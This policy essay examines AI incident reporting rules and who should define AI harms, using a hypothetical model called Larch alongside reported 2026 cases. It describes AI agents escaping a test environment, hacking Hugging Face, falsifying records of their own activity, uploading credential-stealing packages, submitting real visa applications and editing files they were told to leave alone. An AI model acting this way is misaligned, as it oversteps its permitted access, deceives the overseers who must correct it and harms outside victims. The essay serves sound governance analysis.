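- OpenAI lost control of its agents, but nobody died or suffered bodily injury.
- Some agents falsified records of their own activity, but deception counts only if it demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The condition on deception is the most debatable. An agent hiding its actions while breaking into another company seems like good evidence of increased risk. But LawAI points out that a developer can't judge this with confidence, and a company that would prefer not to report can reasonably conclude that the risk didn't increase. Public information also doesn't show whether the internal model was above SB 53's compute threshold.

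A report under SB 53 would have given the state little information anyway. The developer must give the date, explain why the incident qualifies, say whether it involved internal use, and add a "short and plain" description. The law doesn't authorise the Office of Emergency Services to demand a technical investigation or a follow-up.

### What happened at RubyGems

Two months before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI agents uploaded hundreds of packages to RubyGems, a public registry for Ruby code. Some packages tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report this to the AI Office. It has not said whether it reported a third incident, the June breach of an Australian government health portal.

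The same company therefore reported one incident and not another under the same definition. LawAI suggests that legal uncertainty may partly explain this. A lawyer could argue that an attempt to steal credentials is less serious than a successful break-in, or that it affected no physical property. Neither the act nor the guidelines specify when a breach becomes "serious". The Hugging Face report is therefore weak evidence that the EU's rules work, since OpenAI might have reported the incident for other reasons, including that the victim had noticed it.

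Regulators elsewhere have also relied on goodwill and luck to learn of incidents. GovAI finds that the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, the companies that agents had attacked, and AI developers' own disclosures. In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a live US State Department website. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that the model was supposed to fill out a practice form but found the real one when the practice form failed to load. Nobody processed the applications, and a rule that requires reporting only above a casualty threshold would not have covered the incident.

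### One case of smallpox

Public health has an alternative to waiting for casualties. Under the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations, a country must notify the organisation of even a single case of smallpox, SARS or a new human influenza, because one case shows that the virus is circulating and the chance to contain it may last only days.

Gomez and colleagues based their third criterion on this rule. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because no test can confirm a "loss of control" the way a laboratory can confirm smallpox. If Larch's developer tells it to stop working and Larch finishes its current task first, engineers could argue for weeks about whether they had lost control. A list of visible events, such as an agent entering another company's computers, comes closer to the smallpox rule.

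International aviation rules require investigators to examine serious near misses as well as crashes, without assigning blame. A near miss can reveal the same faulty procedure as a collision. The nurse who noticed Larch's wrong dose in November had found a fault that killed a patient elsewhere three months later. Gomez and colleagues found no binding AI rules that require developers to report near misses.

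### Sixty patients in sixty hospitals

Suppose Larch's dosing fault seriously injures one patient in each of 60 hospitals. The total exceeds California's threshold of 50, but SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk by the harm from "a single incident". Larch's developer would argue that these were 60 incidents, while a regulator would argue that they were one because a single fault caused them all. The law has no rule for deciding between them.

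The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires banks and other financial companies to combine related computer incidents that have the same root cause. Under a similar rule, the 60 injuries would count together. Gomez and colleagues applied the same idea to the Grok deepfakes, which were severe as a pattern even though each image was too minor to escalate. They group incidents by whether the cause is a technical fault, a dangerous capability, or the circumstances in which people use the system.

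Somebody has to see all the incidents to group them. Each hospital knows about only one patient. If the hospitals use models from three companies and those models share a flaw, no single developer sees every incident either. Even if the developers shared all their data, it might not be enough. Intelligence analysts, journalists and independent auditors uncovered the Russian influence campaigns in the stress test, and the researchers think AI companies' data alone would not have revealed them.

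Some incidents can't be grouped by cause because they have no single cause. In *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) criticize the Commission's draft reporting guidance for assuming that one system causes each incident. They describe pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market that reacted to each other until prices rose, although nobody had arranged it. In the 2010 "Flash Crash", automated trading systems reacted to each other in a similar way and wiped out nearly a trillion dollars of market value within minutes.

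Imagine that Larch controls the gas pressure in one city and a rival's model controls it in the next. Larch detects a drop and raises the pressure. The other model responds by closing a valve, Larch raises the pressure again, and a pipe bursts. Each model did what its developer intended. The EU's act covers systems that lead to harm "indirectly", so a court might find that both developers should report the incident. But if each developer sincerely concluded that the other's model was responsible, neither would report it.

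Fernández Ashman and colleagues want the guidance to cover interactions between systems explicitly. The draft also has no confidential way for users, researchers and whistleblowers to make reports, and they want one added. In the gas example, an engineer at the pipeline company is more likely than either developer to see what both models did.

### Terms nobody can test

The EU's list of serious incidents includes infringements of laws that protect fundamental rights. To use this as a trigger, a developer would have to list all the relevant laws, work out what infringes each one, and find signs of infringement in its own data. If Larch gives women slightly worse advice about salaries, no log entry will record this as an infringement. Gomez and colleagues also doubt that developers can apply "serious harm to a person's health", since they have no measurable threshold for it. The Commission's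 draft guidance on hospital stays is less useful to a company that sees only conversations than to a hospital.

SB 53's thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage are easy to understand, but they exclude incidents of moderate size. Gomez and colleagues give the example of a cyber breach that affects 10,000 people and causes documented psychological harm. The breach meets neither threshold because nobody is physically injured and the damage is well under $1 billion.

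DORA's thresholds lie between these extremes. They include more than 100,000 affected clients or 10% of users, disruption lasting over 24 hours, effects in at least two EU countries, and a cost above €100,000. A bank can check each of these from its own records on the day of the incident. AI developers could count affected users and hours of disruption too, though these figures would measure a breach's size better than the suffering it caused.

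The stress test's own severity scale was also poorly suited to measuring suffering. The Grok deepfakes and the psychological harm to chatbot users each scored level 3 in several categories of harm but level 4 in none. The scale had no description that fitted distress, emotional dependence or loss of dignity, and no rule for combining several moderate scores into a severe one. Both incidents still escalated because the assessors judged each cluster of cases as a whole. That seems the right result, but the scale doesn't support the judgement behind it, so a company with an interest in a lower score could have stopped at level 3.

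The scale also doesn't account for who is harmed. A chatbot that agrees with a strange theory may amuse one user but deepen another's psychosis. Gomez and colleagues suggest raising the severity score when the people affected are vulnerable. Developers already estimate users' ages and look for signs of mental illness, so they have some of the information needed.

### Harms with no first day

Unlike an explosion, the harm chatbots do to their users' mental health has no identifiable start date. Gomez and colleagues call this kind of harm a "standing condition", meaning that it continues at a low level across a large population, with no single event to report. It differs from the OECD's "hazard", a danger that hasn't yet caused harm, because people are already suffering.

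Event-based reporting rules work poorly for harm that is ongoing and involves no distinct event. If any harm is enough to trigger a report, the trigger is always met and reports provide no new information. Requiring a distinct event means that this kind of harm never triggers a report.

Banks have a similar problem, since some customers lose money to fraud every day. They compare the losses with a normal level and escalate when the losses exceed a set tolerance. The Bank of England also requires firms to decide in advance how much disruption to an important service would be intolerable. A similar trigger for AI would be an unusual change in the rate, severity or distribution of a harm.

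This example uses invented numbers to show how a tolerance might work for Larch. Larch has 10 million users a week. In a typical week over the past year, it encouraged a delusion in 50 out of every 100,000 users, or 5,000 people. The regulator requires a report if the rate exceeds 60 per 100,000 in any week, or stays above 55 for four weeks in a row. The developer then releases an update that makes Larch more agreeable.

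| Week after the update | Users affected per 100,000 | People above the normal level | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 | 200 | No report |
| 2 | 56 | 600 | No report |
| 3 | 58 | 800 | No report |
| 4 | 57 | 700 | No report |
| 5 | 59 | 900 | Report, after four weeks above 55 |

No single week looks alarming, but the rate has stayed high for too long to be chance. With this many users, chance alone would rarely move it by more than two per 100,000. The report gives the regulator a reason to ask questions, though it doesn't prove that the update made anyone ill. The developer can withdraw the update for a random half of users to see whether their rate falls.

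A smaller company would need a wider tolerance or a longer measurement period. A chatbot with only 100,000 users would average about 50 cases a week, and the count would exceed 60 by chance in roughly one week out of 14.

Slow changes are harder to catch. Suppose the regulator resets Larch's normal level every three months, and the rate rises by 4% each quarter. The rise would never exceed either tolerance, but after three years the rate would be 80. A fixed ceiling of 65 would catch the rise in the seventh quarter. The regulator must also watch for changes in the detector, because a better one will find more cases even if Larch hasn't changed.

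Developers have to count the same thing before any of this can work. OpenAI measures signs of psychosis and mania, while Anthropic has studied conversations that might distort a user's beliefs or values. Gomez and colleagues therefore put agreed categories first, continuous monitoring second and tolerances last. Their own paper shows the need to agree on categories first, because it applies OpenAI's figure for psychosis and mania to suicidal thoughts as well, although OpenAI counted signs of suicidal planning separately.

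The banking comparison also has a moral limit, because a bank can refund a customer who loses money to fraud, but nobody can give the lonely man back the months he spent believing his family was plotting against him. Under a tolerance based on last year's rate, harm to the first 5,000 people counts as normal. The tolerance can show that a harm is getting worse, but somebody still has to decide whether the usual level is acceptable.

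### California's response

Governor Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26 on 18 September 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in and similar incidents. The order gave state agencies until 16 November to recommend changes to the law, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The agencies had to consider outside evaluators at AI companies, a "kill switch" for emergencies, and a definition of critical safety incidents that covers "a range of loss-of-control incidents".

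LawAI responded with detailed amendments to SB 53. Its first priority is to make four kinds of event reportable even if they harm nobody:

- unauthorised access to unreleased model weights, or changing or copying them
- a model's circumvention of its developer's controls
- an autonomous cyberattack by a model
- damage to critical infrastructure, or disruption of it

The Hugging Face break-in would clearly have qualified. Developers would also have to report near misses and anything else they consider important for public safety, public health or national security. Larch's wrong dose limit would probably count as a near miss. LawAI would require developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, to discourage them from not looking.

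Other amendments would let the Office of Emergency Services add new kinds of event without waiting for the legislature, compel records and testimony, and order a developer to investigate. Developers would have to keep evidence for five years. The duty would cover all of a frontier developer's models, including small, internal and unfinished ones, so whether it applied to the model that attacked Hugging Face would not depend on how much computation had gone into that model.

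Even this version would leave out companies that don't build frontier models. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, consider that a serious gap. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. If someone released such a worm, frontier developers might never see it.

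California's recommendations came out in November. They would widen incident reporting and cut the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. They would also let officials order an immediate shutdown if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* notes that the recommendations are not binding and need legislation.

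Newsom wanted lawmakers to act before he left office, but a special session looked unlikely by early December. Legislative expert Chris Micheli told KALW that he expected the issue to pass to the new legislature and to Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office on 4 January (*Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session for wildfire liability*, 2026). *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules* (Wolffe, 2026) reported on 2 December that Newsom was planning another order to prepare agencies for rules that lawmakers had not yet passed.

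The federal government moved faster but less formally. In October the White House's Super Intelligence Force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and it put a senior defence official in charge of designing the process, as Hoefer describes. Federal agencies also published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training.

### Objections to wider reporting

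Broader triggers give officials more reports to read. AI agents often ignore small restrictions during tests, for example by editing a file they were told to leave alone, and each case might count as "circumvention of its developer's controls". A state office could receive thousands of these reports and overlook a serious incident. Letting developers group incidents would help, since they could file one report for a fault that appeared 500 times. The law could also require immediate reports only when a model reaches systems outside the company, and let developers summarise the rest every quarter. LawAI's catch-all for incidents that developers consider important probably wouldn't produce too many reports, but it could produce too few, because a company can decide that nothing is important.

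The cost of reporting is a weaker objection for frontier developers, because they are few and rich and already record what their models do. It is a stronger objection for the small companies and volunteer projects that Matias and Zhang's approach might cover. Voluntary channels could serve these smaller groups better, and *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* considers such channels alongside mandatory thresholds. Governments can also avoid making companies report twice. For example, SB 53, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, lets California's Office of Emergency Services designate federal reporting rules that are equivalent to the state's or stricter.

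Companies may also fear that a report will be used against them. California sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face attack. KALW's *Newsom lays out some goals for last six weeks in office* (2026) describes the state's claim that hundreds of agents escaped a test environment and hacked the site. Other developers will remember that lawsuit when deciding whether to disclose their own incidents. The EU's Code of Practice says a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but this doesn't stop anyone from using the facts in it.

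GovAI recommends trying out safe harbours, which protect companies that report early and candidly. LawAI notes that aviation has a similar protection, and suggests that the AI Office could begin by treating developers that report all their incidents as acting in good faith. A safe harbour should have limits, or a reckless company could escape punishment by reporting first. It could reduce a regulator's fines without affecting victims' rights, so the family of the patient who died from Larch's wrong dose could still sue.

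The last objection is that reports contain secrets. A detailed account of how agents escaped could help a rival copy a company's research or help an attacker repeat the escape. SB 53 currently protects secrets so strictly that few people can learn from the reports. The public receives only an annual summary, and the state has no authority to share a report with other developers that may have the same flaw. LawAI would allow confidential alerts to those developers and anonymous findings for the public. There are so few frontier developers that rivals may still guess whose agents escaped. But they need to know about the flaw more than which company had it, and an alert can describe a weakness in a test environment without revealing anything about the model inside it.

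## Who should define these harms?

In effect, California's legislators, European Commission officials and OpenAI's staff have each defined a harm. The legislators wrote the reporting threshold that the Hugging Face break-in fell below, and the Commission officials wrote the guidelines that probably brought it under EU law. After the RubyGems uploads, OpenAI's staff were the first to decide whether the EU needed to be told.

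Courts, standards bodies and the public, including people AI systems have already hurt, could also define these harms. These groups differ in what they know, how fast they can act and who can overrule them.

### The rules developers write

Developers already define harm in detail, mainly in acceptable use policies, the contracts that list what users may not do with a model. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) compared the policies of 30 developers and found 127 different restrictions. Anthropic's policy had 69 of them, while the policy of the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates had six. Misinformation appeared in 26 policies, weapons in seven and content promoting eating disorders in four.

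All 30 policies banned illegal content, so their differences matter most for legal uses. Nine start-ups banned political uses such as campaigning, but Amazon, Google and Meta did not. Klyman concluded that developers alone decided what was acceptable and rarely explained how they enforced their decisions. In January 2024 OpenAI reportedly deleted its ban on "military and warfare" uses. Chinese developers had less freedom. Baidu and DeepSeek took some of their prohibitions directly from government guidance. After a public assembly on AI risks, the Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) recommended that developers show they are enforcing their policies.

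Developers also write rules for the models themselves, and OpenAI publishes its rules in the Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), dozens of employees have contributed text, anyone at the company can propose a change, and staff from several departments approve the final version. Outsiders can comment on the rules, and the company says many changes since 2024 came from public feedback. This process is more open than the practice Klyman described, but OpenAI still makes the decisions.

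The case for letting developers define harms is that they know the most. Unlike a legislature, Larch's developer can see in its logs that users have found a new way to get fake nudes, and can change its rules that week in every country where Larch is sold.

But developers also have a commercial interest in how these harms are defined. Fortune (2025) reported in April that OpenAI would stop testing its models before release for the risk that they could persuade or manipulate people, and would rely instead on its terms of service and on monitoring. OpenAI was deciding whether to run tests that might have delayed its own releases if the results were bad, although it could argue that manipulation is easier to find in real use than in a laboratory.

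Developers also influence legislation. In September 2026 the newsletter AI Central argued that the companies whose engineering caused the Hugging Face break-in had largely written the response to it. Outside audits and embedded evaluators would not fix the test environment that OpenAI's agents escaped from, and these measures would burden developers of open models more than the largest companies. AI Central's claim about who wrote the response is too broad, because LawAI and California's agencies have also proposed changes. It fits the AEGIS draft better, because in that draft a developer proposed the thresholds for stopping its own models.

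A law can use developers' knowledge without giving them the final decision. It could require a company to publish its definitions, explain any change and share its data with a regulator. These requirements would reduce developers' conflict of interest, but somebody else would still have to choose the law's definitions.

### Whose idea of safety?

People who work on "AI safety" disagree about what it covers, so the choice of who defines harm often determines which harms count. In *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office, observed that companies were reportedly investing in technical safety research while cutting the teams that dealt with harms from existing products. They argued for a "sociotechnical" approach, which studies an AI system together with the people and institutions around it. When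 Larch changes the maximum dose of a heart drug, an engineer might ask only why the model did it, while a sociotechnical researcher would also ask why the hospital let software change the limit without a pharmacist's approval.

American policy documents have used "safety" both narrowly and broadly. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) compares the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which included discrimination and bias, with California's SB 1047, which focused on mass casualties and very large financial losses. A hiring model that rejected women could be safe under the bill but unsafe under the Blueprint. Wang calls safety a "boundary object", a concept loose enough for different communities to use even though they define it differently.

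A loose definition of AI safety may help governments agree on a summit declaration, but developers can't tell from it what to report. The simplest definition would count all work to reduce harm from AI as safety work. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) finds that this fits poorly with how many researchers and organisations talk, because they tend to describe their goal as preventing catastrophes from future systems.

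One reason for the narrower focus is that a disaster that killed everyone would harm every group. But Wang quotes Kamala Harris, then vice president, asking about a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfakes, "is that not existential for her?" A government with a limited budget has to decide how much to spend on each danger. If it consults only pandemic specialists, it will probably hear more about pandemics than about deepfakes.

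The public and specialists may also start with different priorities. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Risks to jobs and children had the greatest potential to mobilise them, and existential risk had the least in every demographic group. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* surveyed national-security specialists, and 40% of them saw at least a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing at least 10 million people by 2050. The two surveys asked different questions, and people can believe a message without being moved by it. Still, legislators who relied on only one of these groups might overlook harms that matter to the other.

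### Legislatures, regulators, courts and standards bodies

An elected legislature has the best claim to decide when a chatbot has harmed a lonely man by agreeing that his family is plotting against him. It can bind every company, including those that refuse to sign voluntary codes, and voters can replace legislators who choose badly. It can also weigh protecting him against other users' freedom to complain about their relatives.

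Legislatures are slow, however. The EU's nudification ban was quick for a law but still took effect about eleven months after the Grok scandal. Legislators can reduce this problem by putting the principle in the law and leaving the details to someone who can update them, as the EU did with its standard for safeguards.

A regulator could revise those details as clinicians learned more about chatbots and delusions. The Commission's guidelines on cybersecurity breaches show this advantage. But no legislature voted on the guidelines' wording, and voters can't remove the officials who wrote it. Officials may also become too sympathetic to companies they deal with every week. Governments usually address these risks by making regulators consult the public, give reasons and answer to the courts. A legislature can also take back a power it has delegated.

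A court would know more about the man than any legislature or regulator. A judge could examine the evidence about him, question the developer and decide whether the chatbot had injured him. But a court usually can't consider his injury until he is ill and someone sues, and many people in his condition will never sue. Supporters of courts can reply that only the first victim has to wait for a judgment, because other developers can read it and change their products. Courts work less well for small wrongs, because a girl who loses half an hour of sleep to a sulking chatbot has little reason to hire a lawyer, even if a million other girls lose as much.

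Standards bodies, such as the International Organization for Standardization, bring together engineers, companies and officials to agree on technical specifications. They can supply the kind of detail found in China's national standard for generative AI. In the lonely man's case, a committee could specify how to sample conversations and how many clinicians should label each one.

The public has little voice on the technical committees that write standards. A company can pay an engineer to attend meetings for years, but someone who has lost their job would struggle to take part. The EU helps fund consumer groups and trade unions to participate in its standards work. Even with that funding, a technical committee is poorly suited to deciding moral questions, such as whether it is wrong for an AI to turn someone against their family.

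### When developers asked the public

The people who live with AI systems can give a definition legitimacy that a technical committee can't. People hurt by a system may also recognise harms that its designers overlooked. A workshop report from Stanford Ethics in Society noted that much AI safety work leaves out community advocacy groups, though it did not settle what role they should have. The usual objection is that people know very different amounts about AI. Organisers can inform participants first or ask them only about things they can judge.

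In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked 1,002 American adults to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals (Huang, Liao and colleagues, *Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024). The sample resembled the adult population in age, gender, income and region. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, choosing to agree, disagree or pass. The researchers then removed duplicates and statements that were offensive, irrelevant or unclear, which left 275.

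To choose among these, the researchers used a measure called group-aware consensus. Software sorted the participants into groups with similar voting patterns and found two. The score for each statement is the estimated share of one group that agrees, multiplied by the share of the other:

score = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees)

Suppose group A has 700 members and group B has 300, and 95% of group A but only 50% of group B support a rule. Overall, 81.5% of participants support it, but its score is 0.475. The cutoff in the real trial was about 0.72, so the rule would fail.

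*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this process involves a kind of majority rule. The score partly addresses this objection, because a large group can't simply outvote a smaller one. But it protects only groups that the software identifies. If 20 members of group A reject a rule because it insults their religion and everyone else accepts it, the rule still scores 0.97.

The organisers also shaped the result. They screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI, although such people can still be victims of faked images. They removed a proposal that AI should report illegal activity, because training a model on a new principle would not give it a way to do so.

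Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's. The first showed less bias on nine social dimensions and did equally well in language and mathematics. The research also led Anthropic to add one principle, on respect for disability rights, for its commercial model Claude 3, according to the March 2024 model card.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a later trial with about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Each participant reviewed 5 to 20 prompts and ranked four possible answers to each. An AI model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with it about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience. The 80% figure may overstate support for OpenAI's rules, because the company had already trained the ranking model on human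 preference data. The model may have been predicting what people like in addition to applying the rules.

OpenAI adopted some of the resulting proposals. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), the company clarified that its models may write political content for a broad audience. Participants had also supported allowing erotica for adults and more political content tailored to particular people, but OpenAI postponed a decision on the first and rejected the second. It had some reason to be cautious, since participants had judged individual answers without considering wider effects, such as mass political manipulation or children's safety.

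Less than two months later, OpenAI said it would allow erotica after all. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company was "not the elected moral police of the world", as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in Fortune. Although unelected, OpenAI made the decisions both to postpone the change and later to go ahead with it.

### How much risk will people accept?

Neither company used its trial to ask the public how much danger is acceptable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found no evidence that OpenAI had consulted the public or regulators on that question, so it gave the company's framework a score of 0% on that criterion.

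*Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports a survey of 933 Australians, in which 94% expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. About 80% would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. Half would refuse even a 1% risk in exchange for solving climate change and extending lives by 20 years. These answers suggest that people want much more caution than AI companies have shown, but the question about delay assumed that waiting would cut the risk by 90%, and nobody knows whether it would. Noetel, one of the researchers, used the results to argue for mandatory safety tests.

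Citizens' assemblies give people more time to learn before they answer. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes one that met in French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025. The organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly chosen addresses. Of the 734 people who completed the questionnaire, 177 offered to attend, and the organisers used a weighted lottery to help select 40 with a mix of ages, education and political views. Over four days, the members heard from experts and politicians, then drafted 20 proposals. They asked for a federal AI office and an independent body to check companies' ethical practices, but did not set a figure for acceptable risk.

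The questionnaire also asked who should have the main responsibility for governing AI:

| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Swiss government | 31% |
| Don't know | 27% |
| Independent oversight bodies | 17% |
| European Union | 8% |
| International organisations | 7% |
| Technology companies | 6% |

Only about 10% of the people contacted replied, so the results may overrepresent people with a strong interest in AI. Even so, the results give little support to leaving the decisions to companies.

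The assembly's final report presents its proposals as a basis for debate and doesn't mention any law that changed as a result. Developers ran the two trials that clearly changed a rule or a model, and they chose which results to use. Public input would have more influence if a legislature had to vote on an assembly's proposals, or at least explain why it rejected them.

### Different definers for norms and injuries

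The people who live in a place are the best source of evidence about its social norms. An engineer can't tell Ruth's clients that they are wrong to expect a note when Larch has drafted their letters. People seldom disagree about what counts as a physical injury, but few can estimate whether Larch could help a novice make a pathogen.

The Model Spec already treats safety harms and social-norm harms differently. OpenAI's fixed rules cover catastrophic risks, direct physical harm and illegal acts, and no user can override them. Users can change many of the rules about how a model speaks to them. For example, a user can ask the model to insult him for fun, despite a default rule against abuse. This lets people with different manners use the same model without agreeing on a single standard.

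That freedom makes sense when the user is the only person affected. A body with authority over the user, such as the legislature of the country where the victim lives, needs to define the norms that protect people like the classmate and the airline clerk. Letting users choose may also fail to protect the lonely man, who could tell Larch to stop questioning his beliefs about his family.

Letting specialists alone define physical harm also has problems. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) cites Roman Yampolskiy, who estimates a 99% chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, and Yann LeCun, who considers the chance effectively zero. Specialists disagree so widely that a government could get almost any answer by choosing which ones to consult.

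Consulting a larger and more varied group makes this harder. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated the probability and severity of 24 AI risks over three rounds. The study used the Delphi method, which lets experts revise their answers after seeing the group's. Another approach is to include people from outside research. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) drew on two meetings with representatives of universities, companies, civil society and government, though the participants did not necessarily endorse its recommendations.

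Specialists' estimates of risk also don't settle how much risk is acceptable. The Institute for Security and Technology asked its respondents both how likely a catastrophe was and how much risk they would accept. Among those who answered both questions, 61% put the risk at or above their own acceptable level. Their professional knowledge helps them estimate the likelihood of a catastrophe, but it gives them no more authority than a nurse or a bus driver to decide how much risk is acceptable.

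### Choosing limits and choosing indicators

Elected bodies could choose the harms and limits, while specialists choose the indicators used to measure whether a model has reached a limit. Regulators already claim the power to set some of these limits, but under this arrangement they would need a mandate from the legislature.

*What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (Xiyue, 2026) proposes a similar division of work between citizens' assemblies and specialists. An assembly would consider society's values and how much risk people should bear, and help to set limits in advance on what officials may do in an emergency. After an incident, it would judge whether institutions had acted legitimately. Specialists would diagnose the incident, because that requires speed, technical knowledge and sometimes secrecy. In Larch's case, an assembly could decide beforehand that officials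 may disconnect a model from hospitals for a week without a court order, but engineers would work out why the model had changed the dose.

The table shows how a legislature and specialists might divide the work for three harms. The figures are examples.

| Harm | The legislature decides | Specialists decide |
|---|---|---|
| Help with a biological weapon | No model may add more than 1 in 100,000 to the yearly chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people | Which laboratory tasks to test and what result would indicate that the risk exceeds the limit |
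| Sexual images without consent | Making such an image is a harm even if nobody else sees it | How many requests to test and which workarounds to try |
| Encouraging delusions | A developer must act if Larch encourages delusions in more than 60 of every 100,000 users in a week | Which statements in a conversation count as encouragement |

The division works fairly well for the first two harms. Voters don't need to know how to grow cells to say how much added risk of an attack they would accept. Testers can try many ways of getting around safeguards against faked images without deciding whether consent matters.

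Delusions are a harder case. Suppose one detector flags Larch only when it tells users that their families are plotting against them, and finds 40 cases per 100,000 users. A second detector also flags Larch's failures to question such a belief, and finds 90. Larch exceeds the limit only by the second count. Clinicians can advise on whether leaving a delusion unquestioned makes it worse, but whether a chatbot has a duty to challenge its user is also a question of values.

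Even the choice of unit can change how strict a limit is. Noetel gives the risk of death in commercial aviation as 1 in 30 million per flight, so someone who flies once a week has a yearly risk of about 1 in 580,000. People who want AI to be as safe as flying haven't said which figure they mean, and an AI system that runs all day has no obvious equivalent of a flight. If specialists applied the per-flight figure to a year of AI use, the limit would be 52 times stricter than if they used the weekly flyer's yearly risk.

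The legislature can't choose a sensible limit without technical advice. For example, if it sets the limit for delusions at zero, Larch may have to refuse every conversation about family quarrels. Members need to know that before they vote, and they may want to change the limit once they see which conversations it would block.

Elected bodies should therefore be able to review indicators that involve a choice of values. Specialists could publish the results from both detectors, with examples of conversations that only the second flagged, and a legislative committee could have 60 days to choose which detector to use. In an emergency, the regulator could start using one immediately, and the committee could review that choice later. The committee should also hear from people affected by the harm. The lonely man's sister, for example, might recognise conversations in which Larch never mentioned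 a plot but kept advising him not to call home.

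## What expertise does defining these harms require?

A legislative committee that wants to put "serious psychological harm from a chatbot" into a law needs a psychiatrist to say whether the lonely man had an illness and an engineer to say whether Larch's developer could have noticed. His sister couldn't answer either question. The committee will also need several other people before anyone can enforce the phrase.

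### Drafting one definition

A psychiatrist would start by defining "serious". Many people feel upset after a conversation, so she has to distinguish distress from injury. She might count a mental condition as serious if it keeps someone from working, sleeping or looking after himself for at least two weeks, but count a suicide attempt immediately. She would also look for other causes, such as a new medicine or a family history of psychosis. Clinicians often disagree about such cases, as they did in OpenAI's study, so the committee should consult more than one.

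Social scientists know how people normally treat each other and how to design a test. For example, friends often take our side when we complain about our relatives. A researcher could ask people in several countries when taking someone's side starts to turn them against their family, then write a labelling rule that two people working separately would apply the same way. Without that work, a test might flag Larch for telling a woman that her brother had been unkind.

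Larch's engineers know which signs of an illness might appear in the logs. A log can show that a user was typing at four in the morning for eleven nights in a row, and that this began after an update made Larch more agreeable. The engineers also know what is missing from the logs, such as deleted conversations or the fact that two accounts belong to the same user. A court could use the psychiatrist's two-week rule to decide a lawsuit, but the developer couldn't use it as a warning sign. The law therefore needs a definition of the injury and a separate list of warning signs.

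Biosecurity and cybersecurity specialists work out how harm could happen. For a biological weapon, they list the steps an attacker must complete and mark those where a model could help. For psychological harm, they would ask how someone could cause it on purpose. For example, a former partner who knows a user's password could plant false notes in a chatbot's memory, such as "my sister reads my letters", and the chatbot might treat them as facts. The definition should therefore include harm that a third person initiates.

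A lawyer would worry about the word "from", because the man may also have lost his job or stopped taking his medication. She might borrow "materially contribute" from California's definition of catastrophic risk. She would also specify what the developer has to know before a deadline starts.

People who have lived through the harm can correct all of these drafts. The sister might say that her brother stopped seeing his friends months before he seemed ill. Former users might explain that they cancelled their accounts out of shame, so the developer's records show them as ordinary lost customers. After hearing everyone, the committee might write:

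> A person suffers serious psychological harm from a chatbot if conversations with it materially contributed to a mental condition that either keeps them from working, sleeping or caring for themselves for two weeks or leads to a suicide attempt. A developer must investigate when a user, relative or doctor reports such harm, or when its records show a listed warning sign.

Writing this definition well required people from more than one profession. An engineer working alone might have counted every nurse who chats with Larch during a night shift as a case of harm.

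### The EU's panel of 60

The EU formally recruits specialists to a scientific panel on general-purpose AI. In June 2026, the European Commission announced the appointment of 60 people to the panel in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Most work in academia, according to the Commission. The appointees include Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning, and Markus Anderljung, who co-wrote *Frontier AI Regulation*.

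Applicants needed a doctorate or equivalent experience, and proven scientific impact on AI research or the study of AI's effects. The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) required expertise in at least one of eight fields:

- testing models' capabilities, tendencies and effects
- methods of risk assessment
- technical safeguards
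- misuse, including weapons, manipulation, discrimination and risks to public health
- cyberattacks
- developers' own security
- dangers that emerge from a model's behaviour, such as deception
- measuring training compute

This list suits physical harm better than psychological harm. A psychiatrist could have applied under public health, but the call doesn't mention mental health, and a doctor who has spent her career treating patients may have published nothing about AI. The panel can partly make up for this by holding hearings. Its chair may request one if at least three members want it.

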